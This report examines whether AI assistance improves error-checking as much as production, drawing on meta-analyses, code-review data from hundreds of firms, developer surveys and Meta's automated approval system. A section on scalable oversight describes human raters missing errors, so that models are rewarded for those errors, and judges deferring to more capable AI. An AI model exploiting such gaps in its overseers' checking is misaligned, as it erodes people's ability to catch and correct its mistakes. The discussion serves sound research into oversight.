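# Does AI assistance help people check work as much as it helps them produce it?

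## What would it mean for AI to help checking as much as producing?

Most skilled work involves producing a first version of something, such as a program, clinical note, legal brief or research article, and then checking it for errors before others rely on it. Often a different person does the checking. Large language models, the systems behind tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the producing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The same models can also check work, and companies sell them as code reviewers and as referees of scientific papers, but they may not help equally with both tasks.

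Some economists expect that AI will not help checking as much as producing. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates execution, which produces a first-pass output, from evaluation, which determines whether that output is correct and fit for use. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating tasks, while the cost of verifying the results stays tied to human time, which opens a gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check. They doubt that using AI to check AI can close this gap, since systems that miss similar errors would approve one another's mistakes. The argument is theoretical, but it depends on a premise about checking that experiments can test.

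### Four arrangements

The phrase "AI helps with checking" covers four situations, and a result from one does not carry over to another without further argument.

A person can check human work with AI help, as when a radiologist reads scans with detection software or an official reviews benefit payments after an AI system has flagged the suspicious ones.

Rules on AI-drafted documents tend to assume that a person will check the work unaided. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule for New York's courts that requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. The rule does not address how well such a review works.

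A person may also check AI work with AI help, making them an assisted judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model, an AI system that points out possible errors in a piece of work. They gave its comments to contractors reviewing code written by ChatGPT.

Finally, AI may check work on its own. In what programmers call a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how close AI is to this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* The best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of a set of human-confirmed bugs within its first five comments.

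The arrangements matter because each suggests a different comparison. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time and the AI alone 87.7%. With that gap, a person could improve a great deal with help and still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers call the improvement over the person alone augmentation, and use synergy for a team that also beats the AI alone. Jain and colleagues beat the AI alone, reaching 91.3%, by accepting its verdict where it was confident and sending the doubtful sentences to people who had search results to work from. The OpenAI contractors, with their AI critic's help, caught only about as many bugs as it caught alone, but they filtered out some of the bugs it reported that didn't exist.

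### Counting what a checker finds

Suppose a checker reviews 100 documents, 10 of which contain one error each. The checker reports an error in eight documents and is right about six of them.

| | Document has an error | Document is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reports an error | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Checker passes the document | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of errors that the checker finds, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The two reports about correct documents are false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 6 of 8, or 75%. The four errors in the second row are escaped errors, which remain in the work after checking.

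A checker's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a checker that rejects everything will catch every fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on reviewing code for computer chips, using 114 faulty modules and a correct version of each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty modules, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, and with that many false alarms, an engineer would soon stop reading its warnings.

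Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common errors are. Suppose the checker in the table catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of correct documents, but now reviews 1,000 documents, 10 of which contain errors. It still finds six of the errors, but it also raises 22 false alarms among the 990 correct documents, so its precision drops from 75% to 21%.

Flagging an error does not correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted review in the US food-assistance program, models the two steps separately. In its central case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they are shown, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. A study that reports only the AI's detection rate measures the software's performance but gives little information about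 how many payment errors are corrected.

### Time, quality and errors

Studies of AI help with producing work mostly report time saved or quality gained, while studies of checking report errors caught. The percentages from the two kinds of study can't be compared directly because they have no common unit.

If a tool cuts drafting time by 30% and the writer spends the freed hours writing, output rises by 43%, because each document takes seven-tenths of the time. If another tool raises a checker's catch rate from 60% to 70%, one can correctly describe the gain as 10 percentage points, 17% more errors caught, or 25% fewer errors missed. Deciding which tool helps more requires knowing how many documents there are and how many errors they contain. The catch rate also has a ceiling of 100%, unlike output.

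Quality is harder still, because a quality score mixes correctness with other things. McAleese and colleagues ran into this problem when grading critiques of code. One critique might describe a serious bug correctly but add a false claim, while another makes two minor complaints and no mistakes. They therefore had contractors rate separately whether a critique was comprehensive, whether it caught a particular bug, whether it made things up, and how helpful it was overall.

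Whether AI helps people check work can depend on the measure, even within a single experiment. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems, and so more problems in total, but found no more high-severity ones and saved no time.

### Why a study needs errors it already knows about

Anyone can estimate a checker's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, by examining the reports one by one. The catch rate, the share of all errors that the checker finds, is harder to estimate because in ordinary work nobody knows the total number of errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker for published AI papers. They examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate the catch rate, they had to insert 90 errors into copies of their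 own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

With such planted errors, researchers know how many errors there are to find and can set their difficulty. They can also see what a checker does when there is nothing to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted errors at three levels of severity into 30 recent papers. They also had every AI reviewer read a clean copy of each paper, to count false alarms. Without clean copies, a planted-error study measures only half of the table above. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Litvak points out that it is unknown how many of that system's other comments were mistaken.

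The drawback of planting errors is that they may not resemble the ones people and machines make on their own. Mahmud compared the two on 42 chip designs that each had both a real bug, written by a language model, and an artificial one. The 12 models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 checks and the artificial one in 9 of 504. A likely reason is that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far wider gap for AI review of ordinary software. The F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, was 0.847 on artificial bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

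Planted errors are not always easy to find, however. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, and these bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones in their data. The errors in Litvak's first batch were so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. The harder batch came largely from deleting things, such as the sentence that explains how a study computed its main measure. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. This fits Williams's distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission in legal documents. A checker can look up an invented citation because it is on the page, but must redo part of the work to find something that was left out.

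The alternative is to collect natural errors that somebody has already found. Yang and colleagues used bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. They did not use human reviewers' comments as the standard because some are nitpicking and reviewers overlook valid points. But a collection of found errors omits those nobody has found yet, which badly understates precision. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents' reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed over 18 months. Fewer than 9% of the reports matched one of these bugs, yet evaluators judged about 85% of the reports valid. Most of the apparent false alarms were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed.

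Human checkers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the daily work of a hospital's radiologists, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but laboratory searches that varied only how often targets appeared found an effect in the same direction. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of trials, 16% of those that appeared in a tenth and 30% of those that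 appeared in a hundredth. An experiment with many planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well people check work in which errors are rare.

### The break-even point

A small formula puts producing and checking on one scale:

Escaped errors = N × p × (1 − r)

N is the number of items, p is the error rate (assuming one error per faulty item) and r is the catch rate. With 100 items, an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 60%, 4 errors escape (100 × 0.10 × 0.40), as in the table of documents.

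Now let AI raise output by 30% and change nothing else. There are 13 errors in place of 10, and 5.2 escape. To bring the number back to 4, the checker must let through only 4 of 13, which means a catch rate of about 69%. In general the share of errors missed has to shrink by the same factor by which the errors multiply. If the faster drafts are also worse drafts, the two increases compound:

| Items | Error rate | Errors present | Escape at a 60% catch rate | Catch rate needed to hold escapes at 4 |
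|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 130 | 10% | 13 | 5.2 | 69% |
| 130 | 12% | 15.6 | 6.2 | 74% |
| 130 | 15% | 19.5 | 7.8 | 79% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 8.0 | 80% |

AI can also make drafts better. If the error rate fell to 7.7% as output rose to 130 items, there would still be 10 errors, and checkers would need no help. The benefit may be smaller than this suggests, though, because rarer errors are easier to miss. By the laboratory figures above, checkers would miss 16 targets if 1,000 items contained 100, and 3 if they contained 10, so a tenfold drop in errors would reduce missed errors only about fivefold.

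So far the checker has somehow read all 130 items. If there is time for only 100, the other 30 go out unread with 3 errors in them, and total escapes rise to 7. Getting back to 4 would then take a catch rate of 90% on the items that the checker does read. Gan gives a general expression for the share of output that gets checked:

Checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking that mechanical tests can do at any volume, V is the human capacity for checking, G is the number of outputs, and κ is the human effort needed to check each one. In Gan's example, mechanical tests cover 20% of the checking and people can do half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If output doubles and human capacity stays the same, the share falls to 40%. Faster checking therefore helps even if the catch rate doesn't improve, because people can check more of the work. Human capacity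 can also grow. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, Gan finds that the number of reviews has kept up with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, although reviews are shorter than at their 2022 peak and reviewers are less confident.

Whether to hold the number of escaped errors steady depends on the work. If 4 errors escape in 100 items and 5.2 in 130, the rate is 4% in both cases, so a client who reads a single brief is no worse off with the larger batch. But a program assembled from all 130 pieces contains all of the errors. On a strict reading, AI helps checking as much as producing if the number of escaped errors does not rise as output grows; on a looser reading, it is enough that their share of items does not rise. The formula also counts every error equally, which a hospital or court would not do.

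### Scalable oversight

The same arithmetic applies to training AI. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not reliably judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace two versions of the idea. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues asked how to train AI with limited human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues asked how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the formula, the first problem is a large N and the second is a falling r. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the second problem, since "scalable" can also suggest sheer numbers. Both problems matter because developers commonly train models on human ratings, assuming that judging an answer is easier than producing it. When a rater misses an error, the model is rewarded for it. Proposed remedies include critic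 models and debates between AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes another, which is to split a hard judgment into parts that a person can manage. Most of these remedies keep a human judge and use AI to raise that judge's catch rate as the work grows in volume and difficulty. If the catch rate rises fast enough, people can continue to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that judges who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not, and a judge who simply defers catches only the errors the AI would have caught alone.

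## What do pooled experiments say about help with creating and help with deciding?

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI to people working alone. Few were designed to compare producing with checking. But in some, people make something, such as a summary or a piece of code, and in others they judge something, such as whether a hotel review is fake. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, can therefore give a first indication of whether AI helps more with one than the other.

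Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled experiments in two analyses. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older AI, such as systems that classify images. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers experiments with generative AI, the kind that writes text and code.

### Hedges' g

One experiment may measure the percentage of correct answers, another the minutes people took and a third a quality score out of seven. To average such results, both meta-analyses convert them to Hedges' g, which states the difference between two groups in units of how much individuals vary:

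g = c × (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. The factor c, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate the difference. Suppose people average 70% on a test without AI and 75% with it, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g is about 0.5, and if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When a lower number is better, as with time taken, the researchers flip the sign, so a positive g always means group A did better.

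The scale allows different kinds of results to be averaged, but, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, a gain in speed and a gain in accuracy with the same g may matter very differently in practice. The value of g also depends on how much people's scores vary, so the same 5-point gain would give a g of about 1 if scores varied half as much.

### The 2024 results

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Each experiment had to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so together they gave 370 effect sizes (values of g) for each comparison.

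On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (augmentation of 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (synergy of −0.23).

The researchers then split the tasks into decisions, where people choose among set options or give a number, and creation, where they give an open response. Synergy was −0.27 for decisions and +0.19 for creation. The difference between the two figures was statistically significant, but the creation figure on its own could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

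Many readers took this to mean that AI helps people create and hinders them when they decide. MIT Sloan (2024) announced that combining people and AI for decisions "often fell short", while teams showed much potential in creative work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, likewise contrasts a "performance loss" in deciding with a "performance gain" in creating. But both statements rest on synergy, which is measured against the better partner. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), gives the other comparisons too:

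| Comparison, in Hedges' g | All tasks | Deciding | Creating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 336 | 34 |
| Person with AI against person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.27 | 0.19 |
| Person with AI against AI alone | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.07 |

In the 2024 data, people's improvement over working alone (augmentation) was at least as large when AI helped them decide as when it helped them create. The two figures are too close to rank, because the one for creation rests on only 34 effect sizes and has a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.93. Augmentation is the relevant measure for an organisation that will keep a person in the job whatever happens.

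### Who is better alone

Synergy was much more strongly associated with whether people or the AI did better alone than with the type of task. It was +0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Augmentation, by contrast, was larger where the AI was better (0.74) than where people were (0.40).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, or identified birds in photographs. The researchers simulated the AI, fixing its answers to be right on 22 of 30 items in each task.

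| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over person | Gain over better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The hotel-review workers gained more from the AI than the bird-watchers did, but only the bird-watchers achieved synergy. A strong AI can help a weak judge more, but the pair must then outperform that strong AI to achieve synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another reason, that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

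The original experiment supports a slightly different account, in which people identifying birds could correct the AI, but many did so only after being told where it was weak. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, and they also warned one group whenever an item was of a kind that the AI often got wrong. The figures in the "together" column appear to come from this warned group, the only one that did significantly better overall than unaided people in either task. On two similar species of woodpecker, where the AI was wrong four times in five, people who saw only its answers did worse than people with no AI, and the warning removed that loss.

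The same warnings did not help people correct the AI on hotel reviews. For one kind of review, the AI was right only 20% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the AI's answer. Participants evidently didn't do this consistently. Their overall gain came from accepting the AI's answer more often on the other reviews, where it was nearly always right.

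The larger benefit in creative tasks may also be partly due to the relative skill of people and AI. In the 2024 data, people with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 when creating but by only 0.22 when deciding, which suggests that the AI of the time was often the weaker partner in creative work. The researchers tested each factor in a separate analysis, so we can't tell from the results whether creative tasks are better suited to teamwork or whether text generators before mid-2023 were poor enough for people to improve on.

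Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and AI divide the work. Someone writing a document can supply the ideas and leave the routine passages to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. In one, the AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and left the rest to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Jain and colleagues divided fact-checking in a similar way, and the combination again did better than either people or the AI alone.

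### The 2026 results

For the second meta-analysis, AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction. They found 420 eligible papers with 1,955 effect sizes. The researchers and an AI from a different company both audited samples of 30 papers at each stage. The auditing AI agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may still make similar mistakes.

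Augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure, although almost none of the studies were the same. It may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Synergy was −0.35, based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it was −0.20.

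As in 2024, people gained more from AI where it outperformed them. Generative AI did so mainly in decision tasks, and it did about as well as people in creation tasks. The larger improvements over unaided people therefore came mostly in deciding, the opposite of what one would expect if AI helped people create and hindered them when they decide.

The negative synergy is compatible with this. If an AI improves faster than people learn to use it, people with AI will do better than before and still fall further behind the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found clear losses in studies from 2020 and 2021, but no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 figure suggests that this improvement did not last, though the newer experiments also involved different tasks. A persistent loss where AI is stronger than people would matter for scalable oversight,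 and experiments on judging stronger AI test for it directly.

### From deciding to checking

These experiments don't directly show how well AI helps people find errors. Checking can involve either deciding or creating. A radiologist who reports whether a scan shows cancer is choosing between options, which would count as deciding. A programmer who reviews code writes an open-ended list of problems, which would count as creating under the 2024 definition. In the bird experiment, everyone looked at one picture and answered one question about it. But someone checking a long legal brief has to work out which of its many statements to question, and help with that may be more useful than a second opinion on a statement they already doubt.

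Someone who starts from an AI draft has to notice what is wrong with it, so creating with AI also involves checking, which can reduce the benefit. In another of the experiments with a planned division of labour, for example, people edited AI summaries of posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, higher than the AI's unedited summaries (4.7) but lower than the summaries people wrote themselves (5.8).

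Accuracy, the usual measure in decision experiments, is also a poor guide to checking when errors are rare. The checker in the earlier example finds 6 of the 10 faulty documents among 1,000 and wrongly flags 22 good ones, so is right about 974 documents, an accuracy of 97.4%. Someone who passed all 1,000 without opening them would score higher, with 990 right, or 99%.

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee made a related objection to an early draft of the 2024 paper, arguing that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious failures, and that average performance doesn't capture this benefit. The objection is strong for software, where, as the referee noted, an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that it may be worth including people who prevent a few very serious errors even if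 the AI is more accurate on average, and they recommend measures that weight errors by severity. But this benefit depends on people catching the rare failures, and we can't tell from average accuracy whether they do.

Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 items with no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. Among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, synergy was +0.30 with such feedback and −0.31 without it. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes and is uncertain, and no experiment varied only the feedback. If feedback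 caused the difference, that is discouraging for many kinds of checking, because people who miss an error often never find out.

The results behind these averages also vary widely between experiments. I², the share of the variation among results that sampling error does not explain, was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 analysis. For augmentation, it was 93.8% and 92.9%. In the 2024 analysis, 140 of the 315 effect sizes for decisions scored by accuracy showed positive synergy, although the average was negative. The fact that a task is a decision is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular tool will help with it.

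The factors that might explain these differences remain tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 comparisons exploratory because features of the experiments overlap and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. AI explanations made no significant difference to augmentation in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains in the 2026 one. Because this finding changed with the pool of experiments, it is a weak basis for predicting how AI will affect code review or proofreading.

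A direct test would have the same people produce work with and without AI, and then check work containing planted errors with and without AI. Two recent experiments come close. In one, *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote job application letters with an assistant that sometimes made deliberately wrong suggestions. One group understood how the assistant works inside (a "structural" understanding), and the other understood what it does (a "functional" one). The structural group accepted more of the wrong suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters, but evaluators found no significant difference between the groups' letters in relevance, clarity or tone. People can evidently differ in how well they catch errors while producing work that seems equally good, so a study that rates only overall quality could miss a change in checking. But both groups used AI, so the experiment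 doesn't show how much AI helped people write or check.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested interface features meant to make people think before accepting AI output. The researchers planted errors in the plans that an AI wrote before drafting documents. Every participant had to use the AI, so the experiment can show which features helped people notice the errors, but not how fast or how accurately they would have worked without AI.

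## Has code review kept pace with AI-assisted code writing?

A pull request is a proposed change to a program that its author submits to colleagues before it becomes part of the shared code. One or more reviewers read the change, comment on particular lines, ask for revisions, and then approve or reject it.

The software that handles pull requests logs the time of each step, so researchers can track code writing and review across hundreds of companies without running an experiment. At companies that adopt AI agents, programmers submit more code and then wait longer for approval. Researchers have a harder time establishing whether reviewers also miss more errors, because the logs do not include errors that nobody found.

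### Writing speed

How much AI speeds up programming is uncertain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials comparing the same developers' work with and without AI. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer with AI. Domenic, one of the participants, puts the slowdown at 19% over 246 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%. Checking was part of the reason. Ars Technica's *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* reports that the developers spent less time writing, testing and looking things up, but the time they saved was less than the time they spent prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Reviewing took 9% of their time on the AI-assisted tasks, and they accepted less than 44% of the generated code without changes.

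METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but considers the data unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Presumably they were among those who gain most from it, so the trial probably understates the speedup. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an average speedup of 6%, or 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. METR thinks it likely that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

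Records of everyday work suggest much bigger gains, although they measure output rather than time saved. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with logs of their AI use. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. IT Brew reports an even larger gap for interactive agents, with 741% more lines of code but only 65% more pull requests (changes submitted for review) and 20% more releases.

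The researchers blame human bottlenecks. Review is an obvious candidate, but a release also needs design, testing and a purpose, and AI may just write longer code for the same job. Determining whether review is the bottleneck requires measuring it.

### Before and after agents at several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software companies use to track their engineering teams' work. The version of 4 August 2026 covers about 300 million work events, including code submissions, reviews, tasks and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

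The two Harvard economists use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted AI tools at different times. They compare the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that have not yet done so. If pull requests rose by 40% at the first group and by 15% at the second, the tool's estimated effect would be the difference, 25 percentage points, because the 15% is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all firms alike, such as a general slump in software spending.

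The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, and that this had little to do with how fast the firm was growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started an unusually large project.

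Assistants, which suggest code or answer questions as a programmer works, raised the number of commits by an estimated 9%, but the increases in lines of code and pull requests could be due to chance. Agents, which carry out long tasks with less supervision, raised all three measures substantially.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking work. An issue is a task, and it counts as resolved once its code is in use. Neither assistants nor agents produced a significant increase in resolved issues, and for agents the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether larger tasks explained this, they trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average prediction.

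With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on the study, puts the increase in review time at 49% and reports that revision requests nearly doubled.

A newer version of the study, dated 14 November, has data up to August 2026. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the new version's sample as 720,542 developers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports the new version's main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, and the table compares them with those from August.

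| Change after adoption | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

In the November results, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each took nearly 60% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

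The estimate for finished work is evidently not settled, since 13.7% exceeds the August version's upper limit. Newer agents may explain the larger effects, but the set of firms also changed. In both versions, the amount of code rises much more than finished work does, and review slows down.

### Why finished work lags behind code

Chen and Stratton explain the pattern with a model of software production in which AI changes both the speed of coding and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. If the quality falls, each change needs more review, which can absorb most of the gain from faster coding. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team has 40 hours a week to divide between writing changes and reviewing them.

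| | Hours to write a change | Hours to review it | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Writing takes half as long | 1.5 | 1 | 16 |
| Writing takes half as long, review twice as long | 1.5 | 2 | 11.4 |
| Writing takes no time, review twice as long | 0 | 2 | 20 |

In the third row, programmers write twice as fast, but the team finishes only 14% more. It also has to move people from writing to reviewing, because reviewing now takes up 23 of its 40 hours instead of 10. Firms in the study seem to have made a similar shift. Woodruff reports an estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

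The last row shows that even if writing code took no time, the team could not finish more than it could review. Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years under two assumptions. If review stays as slow as it is now, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These are model results, not forecasts, but the gap between them gives companies a strong reason to want faster review.

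Hiring more staff would not necessarily add review capacity. In the November data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, and new employees take time to learn it. Woodruff also points out that time to approval can fall either because people understand a change sooner or because reviewers approve it with less scrutiny.

### Reviewers who already use AI

Review slowed down even though many reviewers already had AI too. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in the November version had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

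For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft at the time, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Of those who answered a question about keeping up with the volume of reviews, 56% said it had become harder since AI-assisted code writing arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

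Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet none of the study's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16).

The tools may still be useful. The people with the most to review have the most reason to try AI, and one interviewee had built a review agent because reviewing was at risk of taking up eight hours a day. If the busiest reviewers adopt AI first, a survey taken at one moment can miss a real benefit. But the finding suggests that any benefit has been too small to cancel out the extra work.

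The reported gains in quality are weaker evidence than they look, since reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed. The same survey also contains less comfortable answers. At least half the time, 54% of respondents found that the AI's comments failed to catch all the important issues, and 46% worried as often that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Newman and colleagues also asked how several other problems had changed:

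| Problem for the reviewer | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change too large | 60% | 13% |
| Author could not explain or justify the change | 49% | 26% |
| Own review less thorough than intended | 47% | 19% |
| Code subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| Change merged without the reviewer's intended review | 19% | 14% |

The last two rows show no statistically significant change, so the developers are not reporting a general collapse in standards. They complain mainly about large changes and authors who do not understand their own submissions. One interviewee said of hurried authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

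Developers used to do much of the checking as they wrote the code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, suggests how much of that checking has been lost. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The share was about one in ten among those with up to seven years' experience and about half among those with eight or more. All but one of the developers had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

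An author who submits code without reading it leaves the first reading to the reviewer, who knows less about what the code was meant to do. This may be why, when Newman's survey asked which remedies other than AI review had helped most, respondents most often chose having authors review their own work before submitting it. The survey can't show whether such self-review reduces errors, and only 9% of the people invited took part.

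### Letting AI approve the safest changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these figures suggest that each developer produced about three times as many lines. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

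Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. A statistical model first estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious failure. By default, code written by people qualifies only if it ranks in the safest 5%, while AI-generated changes from sources with a good record can qualify if they rank in the safest half. A language model then checks the change and blocks automatic approval if it finds any of a list of risks or if its confidence is too low. Further automatic tests follow. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use.

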